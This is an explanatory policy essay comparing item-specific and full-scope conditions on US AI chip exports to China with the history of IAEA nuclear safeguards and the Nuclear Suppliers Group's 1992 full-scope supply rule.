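# Item-specific and full-scope conditions on exported AI chips

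## Chip exports, nuclear safeguards and the question of scope

AI chips are the high-end processors that companies use in data centres to build and run artificial intelligence. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The US government decides which foreign buyers may have them, and it can attach conditions to the sales it allows. An item-specific condition applies only to the exported chips and what comes directly from them. A full-scope condition makes the sale depend on rules for all relevant AI work in the buyer's country, including work that uses chips made there. Governments that export nuclear reactors and fuel faced the same choice, and in 1992 they agreed on full-scope conditions.

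The choice between item-specific and full-scope conditions matters most in a country that uses imported chips alongside its own. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has so far relied on Nvidia chips to train its models, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*. It plans to run the models on at least 160,000 chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, at a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) attributes the plan to people familiar with it, and Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order. If Washington licensed a new batch of Nvidia chips for a company in this position, the licence conditions could cover only that batch, or they could also cover the Huawei chips, which Nvidia neither made nor sold.

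### Chips, compute and licences

Compute is the processing power that AI developers use to train and run their models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the stage in which a system learns from vast amounts of data, and the part of development that needs the most compute. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Running the model, also called "inference" or "deployment", means using those weights, for instance to answer a user's question. Running one copy takes far less compute than training the model, though a company may run a great many copies at once.

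Chinese companies use domestic chips to train models as well as to run them, so conditions on imported chips would not cover all their training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, as Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* notes.

US export rules compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A threshold of 12 million TPP in a US rule of November 2026 equals about 750 H100s, a conversion that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Analysts often measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents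 instead, meaning the number of H100s with the same processing power. Neither unit accounts for memory or the links between chips, so two stocks with the same total may not be equally useful.

With that caution, the compute of Huawei and Nvidia chips in China can be roughly compared. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research organisation's data centre directory, puts one operating site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, all from Huawei chips. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 Nvidia H200s each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100, so the Huawei site has about eight times the compute of any one of those companies' H200 stocks. A condition on the H200s alone would not cover that site.

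The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides on these sales under the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations give each controlled item a code, and the code, the destination and the buyer together determine whether the exporter needs a licence. BIS can then refuse the application, approve it, or approve it on conditions. It may also fix conditions in advance for a whole class of sales, as it did for the H200 in January 2026, when it replaced a presumption of refusal for China with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms:

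- exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the company shipped to US customers for domestic use;
- Chinese customers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening;
- an independent party had to test the chips in the United States.

Some of these terms bind the seller and some the buyer. None of them touches the Chinese chips that the same buyer may own.

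American conditions can also apply to an American chip for years after it is exported. The regulations cover resale to another country and transfers within one, and under the rule of November 2026 a foreign data centre may need permission to change whom its installed chips serve, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Whether the conditions can extend to the buyer's other equipment is a separate question.

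A licence also does not oblige anyone to buy, so a supplier can impose conditions, of whatever scope, only if the recipient still wants the chips on those terms. Washington approved ten Chinese companies for the H200, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. AsiaOne reports that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

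### Who does what in nuclear supply

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that they stay peaceful. These checks are called safeguards. Operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site and monitor the material with seals and cameras between visits. A state accepts safeguards by agreement, and the agreement determines which material and facilities they cover. If the agency finds that a state has broken its obligations, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

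The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other state that joins promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, the treaty affirms its right to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate on disarmament. Most countries therefore accept broad safeguards by joining the treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A supplier dealing with one of them could not rely on the treaty to cover the country's whole nuclear programme, and had to decide for itself how much safeguards coverage to require.

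Exporting governments agree on conditions for nuclear exports through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It first met in London in November 1975 and has 48 members, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The members adopt guidelines by consensus. One set covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and another covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. The group is voluntary and not based on a treaty. It carries out no inspections and has no formal way to enforce its guidelines, so each government applies them through its own export licences. Since 1992, members have required, with some exceptions, IAEA safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear activities as a condition of new supplies of specially nuclear items to states without recognised nuclear weapons.

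### Scope and content

Any condition of supply has four parts: what it covers, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. The 1992 nuclear condition covers all of the recipient's nuclear material, present and future, and requires the recipient to account for it and admit inspectors. The IAEA checks compliance, and a state that cheats may lose further supplies and be referred to the Security Council. The H200 terms cover the licensed sales and require volume limits, screening and tests. BIS and an independent tester check compliance, and a company that breaks the rules risks penalties and the loss of future licences.

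This section is about the scope of a condition, meaning which chips it covers. Scope is easy to confuse with content, meaning what the condition requires, because people who want "tougher" export terms may mean either. Suppose a company has 10,000 licensed H200s in one building and Huawei chips equivalent to 80,000 H100s in the next. The supplier might require resident inspectors in the first building, a log of every training run and the power to switch the chips off. These requirements are about as strict as one could imagine, but they would cover only a ninth of the company's compute, and the company could still train whatever it liked on the Huawei chips.

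The supplier could instead require the company to file one form a year stating how many AI chips of any make it has and where they are. This requirement is mild, but it covers all 90,000 H100-equivalents. The supplier would learn of the second building but have no say over its use. The better condition depends on what the supplier fears. If it fears that someone will resell the H200s or put them to military use, the inspectors help and the form does little. If it fears a dangerous model from anywhere in the country, even the strictest controls on the first building are not enough, because they don't cover the second.

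### How far compute resembles fissile material

The nuclear precedent is relevant because chips have some things in common with fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large-scale AI work is detectable, since it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can deny them to a buyer. Governments can count them and measure their performance. Very few companies can make them. In this last respect, compute may be even easier to control than nuclear goods. The goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, according to a 2019 count that the paper cites, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

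The same paper compares AI training to uranium enrichment. Both are slow, expensive processes whose products can be used for safe or harmful purposes. More precisely, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This matters because nuclear safeguards mainly track material, and the material that passes through a chip is data.

Many people think the comparison is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the common objections: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, it is hard to detect, private companies develop it, experts disagree about the risks, and it changes fast. Hatz argues that a precedent can be useful without being a close match. If a policy worked for uranium but would fail for chips,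 the reason is worth knowing. That seems right for the question of scope, which depends on what a supplier can ask of a recipient that has its own resources. It is less reassuring about whether the supplier can check the recipient's answers.

Inspectors can identify uranium and plutonium by the radiation they emit, and border posts can screen for it. Chips emit no radiation, so they are not hard to hide in transit, although a large data centre is.

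AI chips also have many more uses than nuclear material. Enriched uranium goes into reactors, a few kinds of research and medical work, and bombs. The same AI chips can serve a bank, a hospital, a shopping site or a weapons laboratory, so knowing that they exist is not enough to know what they are used for. A rule for all of a country's compute would therefore affect far more of its economy than a rule for all of its nuclear material.

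AI chips also become outdated faster than enriched uranium, which remains usable for decades. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A simple count of chips therefore soon becomes outdated, as does a fixed threshold. Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and software to keep lowering the cost of any given AI capability, until some risky capabilities require no controlled chips.

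The supply of AI chips may also become less concentrated. Mint reports that Huawei will probably make only a few hundred thousand of its newest chips in 2026 because it is short of advanced memory and other components. Even that modest output weakens the comparison with nuclear exports, because a supplier's bargaining power comes from concentrated supply.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, and this is the hardest difference from the nuclear case to get around. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. But as Sastry and colleagues point out, published weights let a person with moderate skill use a model without the enormous compute needed to train it. Weights can also move without a leak or a public release. If DeepSeek trains a model on Nvidia chips and runs it on Huawei's, it moves the model from imported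 to domestic equipment as a file, without any chip crossing a border.

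## Item-specific nuclear safeguards and what they left uncovered

A state can make plutonium in an imported reactor and then take it to a plant it built without foreign help. The IAEA wrote rules for such cases in the 1960s, and they remain the standard example of an item-specific condition. Chip suppliers face a more serious version of this problem when model weights are copied.

The IAEA's first safeguards system dates from 1961. According to the opening table of *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), the agency extended that system to large reactors in 1964 and replaced it in 1965. It then added provisions for plants that reprocess spent fuel, which means chemically separating out the plutonium, and for plants that convert uranium or make fuel. The 1968 version is numbered INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, usually shortened to INFCIRC/66.

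These rules bind a state only once it signs a safeguards agreement incorporating them, in which it promises not to use certain items for any military purpose. Often a sale prompts the agreement, because the supplier and recipient ask the IAEA to safeguard the items sold. A state can also volunteer some of its own activities for safeguards, or accept safeguards in return for help from the IAEA.

### What the safeguards cover

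Under such an agreement the IAEA applies safeguards to nuclear material that

- the recipient has received under the agreement, or has volunteered;
- the recipient has produced, processed or used in a supplied or volunteered facility, such as a reactor;
- the recipient has produced in safeguarded material, or by using it;
- the recipient has placed under safeguards in exchange for other material.

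Item-specific safeguards covered the supplied item and also the nuclear material used in it or produced with it. If a state imports a reactor and fuels it with uranium from its own mines, safeguards cover both the uranium and the plutonium that forms in it, because the state is using a supplied facility. If the state builds the reactor itself and imports only the fuel, safeguards still cover the plutonium, because it came from safeguarded material. If the state then separates that plutonium and makes new fuel from it, safeguards also cover any plutonium the new fuel produces, and the same applies to each later round of fuel.

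A domestically built reactor may run on a mixture of imported and domestic fuel. How much of its plutonium comes under safeguards depends on what share of the fissionable isotopes in the core, the atoms that sustain the chain reaction, is in safeguarded fuel. If the share is 30% or more, safeguards cover all the plutonium the reactor makes. If it is lower, they cover only the same share of the plutonium. For example, if a reactor makes 10 kg of plutonium a year and 40% of the isotopes are in safeguarded fuel, safeguards cover all 10 kg. At 20%, they cover 2 kg, and the state can use the other 8 kg for any purpose.

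A state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium from safeguards, and plutonium from a reactor that makes no more than 100 grams a year is exempt without a request. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a first bomb, so these exemptions leave out only small amounts.

How often inspectors may visit a reactor also depends on the quantity of nuclear material. The agency measures this in "effective kilograms", which give more weight to material that is more useful for weapons, so 1 kg of plutonium counts the same as 10 tonnes of natural uranium. There are no routine inspections up to 1 effective kilogram, and inspectors have a right of access at all times above 60.

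### Safeguarded material in the recipient's own plants

When fuel from an imported reactor goes to a reprocessing plant that the recipient built, inspectors monitor the plant only while the fuel is there. The annexes to INFCIRC/66, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), let the state and the agency agree to confine inspections to the fuel store until the fuel moves further into the plant. If the operators cannot process safeguarded and other fuel separately, safeguards cover everything in that run. The state and the agency then choose which part of the output stays under safeguards. Inspections stop once no safeguarded material remains, and the plant can then process fuel from an uninspected reactor.

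Inspectors are thus holding the state to an amount of material of a certain quality, and don't need to know which atoms came from abroad. The rules on blending take this furthest. Suppose a state mixes 100 kg of safeguarded uranium, enriched to 4%, with 1,000 kg of its own at 2%. The safeguarded part contains about a sixth of the fissionable isotopes in the mixture, too little to bring the whole of it under safeguards. The state must instead keep enough of the blend under safeguards to match the effective kilograms it started with. For uranium at 1% or more, these equal the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

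100 × 0.04² = 0.16 effective kilograms

The blend is enriched to about 2.18%, so the state needs about 336 kg of it (0.16 ÷ 0.0218²). Diluting the supplied uranium has more than tripled the weight under safeguards.

A state can also exchange safeguarded material for its own, with the agency's agreement. The replacement must normally be the same element, contain at least as much fissionable material by weight, and have a similar or higher concentration of it. The depleted uranium left over from enrichment therefore cannot replace natural uranium. As an exception, the agency may accept plutonium in place of uranium enriched to no more than 5%. The NPT Briefing Book text also allows a state to substitute weapons-grade uranium for the plutonium in spent fuel for up to six months while it reprocesses that fuel.

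INFCIRC/66 calls these exchanges "substitution". Critics of nuclear exports use the same word for a different practice, in which a country runs its power stations on imported fuel and so frees its own uranium for weapons. The exchange rules do not cover this, because the freed uranium was never under safeguards.

### When safeguards end

Safeguards on a quantity of material end if the state returns it to the supplier, uses it up, dilutes it until it has no relevant nuclear use, or exchanges it with approval. If domestic uranium came under safeguards only because the state used it in an imported reactor, those safeguards can end once the uranium is out of the reactor. The state must first separate out any plutonium made under safeguards, or end the safeguards on that plutonium in another permitted way. The state can export safeguarded material only after the IAEA is satisfied that suitable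 safeguards will apply at the destination or that another permitted case applies.

INFCIRC/66 left a larger gap because its safeguards also lapse when the agreement behind them expires. The rules describe it only as "desirable" for agreements to keep covering the plutonium a state produces. A short agreement could therefore expire while the imported reactor still had decades of use left. The IAEA's board addressed this in a 1973 paper, GOV/1621, which linked the length of an agreement to the period in which the recipient uses the supplied items. Suppliers later added those terms to their common export guidelines.

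### The technology clause of 1978

A state that has run an imported enrichment plant for ten years may know enough to build another. INFCIRC/66 includes "information" among the things whose supply can lead to a safeguards agreement, but its list of covered material omits material a state makes in a copy of a supplied plant. Suppliers did not close this gap in 1974, when a committee of NPT members set minimum terms for exports to countries outside the treaty. According to Strulak's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993), these terms covered the exported items and the nuclear material produced with them. Strulak, a Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, writes that India's nuclear test of May 1974 and other countries' efforts to acquire a complete fuel cycle then pushed the main suppliers towards stricter terms.

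The result was a set of guidelines that fifteen governments accepted in September 1977. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), or INFCIRC/254, contains the text. Paragraph 6 deals with three kinds of plant: reprocessing, enrichment, and the production of heavy water, which some reactors need in order to run on natural uranium. Before exporting such a plant, its critical components or the technology for it, the supplier should obtain two undertakings from the recipient:

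- IAEA safeguards will apply to any plant "of the same type" that the recipient builds during an agreed period;
- a safeguards agreement will be in force at all times that lets the IAEA inspect any plant of these kinds that the recipient, or the supplier in consultation with it, identifies as using the transferred technology.

An annex defines a plant's type by the process it uses. If the supplier transfers centrifuge technology, every other centrifuge plant in the country is of the same type, but a gaseous diffusion plant is not. The agreed period is at least 20 years from the first operation of the transferred plant or, if the supplier sent only know-how, from the first operation of a plant of that type built after the transfer.

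During this 20-year period, there is a "conclusive presumption" that any plant of the same type uses the transferred technology. The recipient cannot escape safeguards by arguing that its own engineers worked everything out, and the supplier does not have to prove what they learned. The presumption matters because the guidelines define technology narrowly, as non-public technical data in physical form that the supplying country has designated as important, and an engineer's experience is hard to fit under that definition.

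Suppose a transferred centrifuge plant starts up in 1980 and the recipient agrees to the minimum period, which ends in 2000. A second centrifuge plant that opens in 1995 comes under safeguards automatically, and it stays under them after 2000 because the period limits only the presumption. A third plant that opens in 2005 comes under safeguards only if one of the governments identifies it as using the transferred technology, and the recipient has an obvious reason to say that the design is its own.

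The clause covered much domestic equipment, but only equipment similar to an import. Its list did not include power reactors, so a country could buy one reactor under safeguards and build copies without safeguards. The clause also depended on national export laws, some of which did not exist yet. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland told the IAEA in 1978 that they could not fully implement the technology rules until they had passed suitable legislation. Even so, suppliers kept the clause when they revised the guidelines in 1992, and it is still paragraph 6 in the IAEA's published text of that revision.

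### Parallel programmes

Pakistan is the clearest example of what an item-specific condition can miss. Canada supplied a power reactor near Karachi, which started up in 1971 under IAEA safeguards. When Pakistan refused stricter terms in 1976, Canada stopped sending fuel, and Pakistan learned to make its own. Under the INFCIRC/66 rules, this domestic fuel came under safeguards as soon as it entered the reactor, as did the plutonium that formed in it. The condition therefore continued to apply after the trade had ended.

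Meanwhile, Pakistan was building a centrifuge plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European enrichment company's operations in the Netherlands. Kahuta produced highly enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and no safeguards agreement covered it. Even perfect accounting at the Karachi reactor would not have revealed this, because Kahuta needed neither the reactor nor its plutonium. The technology clause did not apply either, because it depends on an undertaking that the recipient gives in exchange for a supply, and nobody had supplied the designs to Pakistan.

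In 1975 Brazil openly agreed to buy reactors and jet-nozzle enrichment technology from West Germany, all under safeguards. Within a few years the Brazilian navy was developing gas centrifuges in a separate programme without safeguards, and in 1987 Brazil's president announced that the country could enrich uranium. The suppliers' 1978 list treats jet-nozzle and centrifuge plants as different types, so a sale of jet-nozzle technology would have created no presumption about centrifuge plants, no matter how much the navy's engineers had gained from Brazil's contact with German industry.

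Argentina imported power reactors from West Germany and Canada under safeguards, but in 1983 it revealed that it had also built an unsafeguarded gaseous diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu. Argentina and Brazil closed this gap through a bilateral agreement in 1991. They agreed to renounce nuclear explosives and set up a joint agency to check the material in all their nuclear activities, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

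India copied safeguarded reactors, and the technology clause did not cover the copies. Canada had helped India build power reactors in Rajasthan, which came under safeguards. India then used the design for more reactors, including two near Madras that started up in the 1980s without safeguards. Plutonium from the Madras reactors was not subject to inspection, though plutonium from the very similar Rajasthan reactors was.

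India's CIRUS reactor often appears in the same list, but there the failure lay in the content of the condition, which lacked inspections and did not clearly rule out a "peaceful" explosion. Canada agreed to supply this research reactor in 1956 and the United States provided heavy water for it, both on a promise of peaceful use. The IAEA had no safeguards system until 1961, and CIRUS never came under one. India used the reactor's plutonium in its 1974 test and maintained that the explosion was peaceful. If the terms of INFCIRC/66 had applied, they would have covered the reactor and all of that plutonium, since CIRUS, at 40 thermal megawatts, was far above the exemption for reactors under 3 megawatts. Suppliers have since dealt with the wording. Under the 1978 guidelines, they ask recipients to rule out any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose.

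Pakistan's legal position also differed from that of Iraq, whose secret weapons programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Some of the secret work went on close to sites that inspectors were visiting, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. Once the programme was found, the IAEA could report it as a breach, whereas Pakistan's plant at Kahuta broke no safeguards agreement. Other governments objected to the plant, but they could not say that Pakistan had promised to admit inspectors.

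### India, Israel and Pakistan today

Only India, Pakistan and Israel still have INFCIRC/66-type safeguards. India's main agreement dates from 2009, the year after suppliers exempted it from their full-scope rule, and covers the facilities that India lists as civilian. Pakistan's agreements cover its power reactors, including those that China supplied. In Israel, safeguards apply to a small American research reactor at Soreq but not to the French-built reactor at Dimona, which most outside analysts believe produced the plutonium for Israel's weapons.

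In its annual conclusions for 2024, the IAEA found that the safeguarded items in these three states had remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Pakistan, for example, does not appear to have taken plutonium from its safeguarded power reactors for bombs. This finding is consistent with all three countries having nuclear weapons, because the material in those weapons comes from places the agreements do not cover.

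For a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can reach a conclusion about all the nuclear material the state has declared. If the state has also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, the agency can look for undeclared material and activities too. If it finds no sign of either, it can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Inspections at Karachi and Soreq, however thorough, could not support that conclusion about Pakistan or Israel.

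The agency is now refining how it plans inspections for a whole country. Its analysts identify the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material, including routes through undeclared plants, and estimate how long each would take. They then direct most effort to the shortest and most sensitive routes. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 the agency had applied the refined method to 45 states, all with comprehensive agreements and additional protocols. The agency had not yet assessed how the method might apply to the INFCIRC/66 states. In India and Pakistan, at least, the shortest route to weapons material runs through plants that inspectors have no right to enter.

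## Full-scope safeguards and the supply rule of 1992

A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons agrees not to run a plant like Kahuta without inspections. After the suppliers' decision of 1992, countries outside the treaty faced the same demand when they sought to import a reactor.

### What a full-scope agreement covers

The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), or INFCIRC/153. A state that signs such an agreement accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control anywhere. Source material means natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, while special fissionable material means plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233. Diplomats call these agreements "full-scope" or "comprehensive".

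Full-scope safeguards don't require a link to an import or a volunteered facility, as safeguards under INFCIRC/66 do. If a state buys one reactor and builds a copy, they cover the fuel and plutonium in both, and in any reactor the state builds later.

Inspectors check the state's accounts against their own measurements. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should then have 520 kg. If inspectors find 517 kg, 3 kg is "unaccounted for", and they have to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. They aim to detect whether a state has diverted a significant quantity while there is still time to act, and to deter states from trying.

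Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Mines and ore-processing plants are exempt, although the state must report some exports and imports of less refined uranium.

The full-scope agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT, and it can suspend older item-specific agreements while it is in force. If the state leaves the treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, those older agreements can apply again, but they would not cover plants the state built itself.

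### The recipient's duty and the supplier's duty

Article III.1 of the NPT requires each member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, even if it never imports anything. Article III.2 forbids every member to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is "subject to the safeguards required by this article".

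A buyer that belongs to the NPT has already accepted full-scope safeguards, so the supplier has little more to ask. For buyers outside the treaty, the supplier's duty depends on how Article III.2 is read. On a broad reading, "the safeguards required by this article" are the ones described in Article III.1, which cover everything, so a treaty member may not sell a reactor to Pakistan while Pakistan has any uninspected plant. On a narrow reading, the phrase refers only to the exported material and whatever the buyer makes with the exported equipment. Because Pakistan never accepted Article III.1, the supplier would then only have to make sure that those items are under safeguards.

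Suppliers have mostly acted on the narrow reading, though the wording alone doesn't settle the matter. From 1971 a group of them met in Vienna, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what Article III.2 required in practice. The UN Secretariat's *Other Activities Relevant to Article III* (1995) sets out the conditions they chose for exports to states outside the treaty. The buyer promises not to use the supplied material, or material from the supplied facility, in nuclear explosives. It accepts IAEA safeguards on the same things, and it re-exports them only to buyers that accept safeguards too. A country could meet all these conditions and still run a weapons plant that they don't cover.

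NPT members who reviewed the treaty in 1975 noted these minimum conditions and urged suppliers to extend them to all of a buyer's peaceful activities. This suggests they saw full scope as a further step, not something the treaty already required. In 1980 they disagreed about whether to make it a condition of supply, which was one reason they could not adopt a final declaration. The committee was still discussing a full-scope condition decades later (Zangger Committee, 2005), but it has not adopted one. In March 2026 it described the same three conditions to the latest review conference (Zangger Committee, 2026).

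The narrow reading gave countries an incentive to stay out of the NPT. A member that bought a reactor had to open its whole nuclear programme to inspectors, while a non-member could buy the same reactor and open only that. Developing countries in the treaty complained that suppliers did too little to distinguish them from countries outside it. A full-scope condition removes much of the advantage of staying out, at least for a country that needs imports.

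### From national rules to a common one

Some governments required full-scope safeguards before suppliers agreed on a common rule. Strulak lists Canada as the first, in 1976, followed by Australia and Sweden in 1977 and the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978. Japan and Germany adopted the requirement only in 1989 and 1990. A supplier acting alone risked losing buyers to competitors with easier terms.

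France was the main obstacle to a common rule in the 1970s. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from British archives. In September 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven original suppliers supported full-scope safeguards, and that two more would accept them if France did. France had not joined the NPT and regarded it as discriminatory, so it did not want its export policy to depend on the treaty. It also wanted to avoid a standing organisation to control nuclear trade.

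The British considered a compromise they called "contamination". If safeguarded material ever passed through a plant, the whole plant would come under safeguards, even after the material had left. Officials did not expect France to like this much better, but they hoped it might settle for something in between, with full-scope safeguards only for buyers of sensitive equipment and technology. In November 1975 France accepted common guidelines that included none of these rules.

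After September 1977 the group did not hold another full meeting until 1991. The Carter administration had turned to stopping the spread of reprocessing, and France saw little point in more talks. Strulak blames the pause mainly on suppliers who put commercial interests first, while Stewart gives more weight to France's position on the NPT. The adoption dates partly support Strulak, since Japan and Germany waited until 1989 and 1990, so France cannot have been the only reluctant supplier.

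The discovery of Iraq's secret programme and the end of the Cold War made agreement easier. By March 1991 France had told others it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and it was reconsidering its position on the NPT, which it joined in August 1992. At a suppliers' meeting in October 1991, Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands announced that they had adopted the policy, according to an archive summary of a British file, *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96*. A summary of other notes in the file, *Page 4 from FCO 177-96*, lists Switzerland instead of the Netherlands. At the same meeting Germany, with Australian support, proposed writing the requirement into the group's guidelines.

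Twenty-seven governments, including Russia, adopted the policy in Warsaw on 3 April 1992 and formally amended the guidelines at Lucerne in 1993. By then most members already had a national version of the rule, but British officials noted that the terms varied and implementation had been patchy. The common rule made it harder for a buyer to play one member off against another.

### The Warsaw statement, clause by clause

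Under the main rule, clause (a) of the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), suppliers should not authorise exports of specially nuclear items to a state without nuclear weapons unless that state has a full-scope agreement in force, not just signed. The agreement must cover "current and future" activities, so listing only the buyer's existing plants does not meet the condition.

The clause applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India, which first tested one in 1974, counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state and comes under the rule. The rule does not cover China, even though China also buys foreign reactors.

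Clause (a) also leaves out dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, for which the suppliers adopted separate guidelines at the same meeting. They agreed to refuse a dual-use item if the buyer would use it for explosives or in an unsafeguarded nuclear programme, or if there was an unacceptable risk of diversion to such work. A factory in India could therefore still buy a listed machine tool to make car parts. The suppliers required full-scope safeguards only for goods made specially for nuclear work. AI chips have many civilian uses, so they are more like the machine tools.

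Under clause (b), the safety exception, a supplier may in exceptional cases sell to a state without full-scope safeguards if the items are "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and those facilities are under safeguards. The exception exists because an unsafe reactor also endangers neighboring states. But no one other than the supplier has to agree that the items are essential. The supplier only has to inform the other suppliers and, "if appropriate", consult them.

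Clause (c) exempts existing agreements and contracts. The suppliers stressed the importance of bringing all supplies into line with the policy, but they set no deadline and published no list of exempt contracts. An old agreement that mentioned future cooperation in general terms could perhaps cover reactors not yet ordered.

Under clause (d), each government may add its own conditions. The common rule is therefore a minimum, and a supplier can set tighter terms without the group's permission.

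The statement also calls on exporters outside the group to adopt the same policy. In 1994 the group tried to stop outside countries from importing items from members and passing them on to buyers without full-scope safeguards. It also agreed that a supplier should refuse any export that might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer met all the formal conditions.

NPT members endorsed the policy at their 1995 conference. The text, which the Zangger Committee (2000) reprints, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards and make a binding promise not to acquire such weapons before they receive new supply. Developing countries had objected that suppliers were making rules without them and holding back their development. The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* finds little empirical evidence that export controls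 infringe their rights. NTI reports that suppliers have refused few NPT members, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with unsafeguarded programmes. Most buyers had already accepted full-scope safeguards by joining the treaty, so the new condition required nothing more of them and was aimed at a handful of other countries.

### What full scope still leaves out

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have no duty to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. They have volunteered some civilian facilities, partly to share the burden that inspections place on industry in other countries, but they choose which ones and keep their weapons programmes outside safeguards. The suppliers therefore ask other countries to meet a full-scope standard that several of the suppliers do not meet themselves.

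States without nuclear weapons can also withdraw material from safeguards for some military uses, because the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, a state that wants to fuel a submarine must tell the IAEA, confirm that it will not use the material for explosives, and agree on how long safeguards will be suspended. It must also keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the agency about such arrangements.

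This exception is more serious than the one for mines, because submarine fuel can be weapons-grade uranium and inspectors may not see it for decades. A supplier can keep its own exports out of the exception by requiring peaceful use, but the buyer could still use the exception for its domestic material.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Undeclared plants are a different problem, because a full-scope agreement covers them but inspectors may not find them. Iraq's secret programme broke the country's safeguards agreement, and the IAEA didn't find it.

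Inspectors in the 1980s looked for misuse of known material at known sites, as VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) explains. They spent most of their effort in Canada, West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries and seemed increasingly unlikely to build bombs. That makes sense if their job was to check accounts, since the largest accounts need the most checking. But inspectors who check accounts can find discrepancies only in material that has been recorded. In the fuel plant example, they might find the missing 3 kg, but they would learn nothing about a second plant that the state had never declared.

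After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and in 1991 they uncovered the full extent of the programme. The IAEA's board then formally found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. The agreement's wide scope made that finding possible, but it had done little to expose the secret work.

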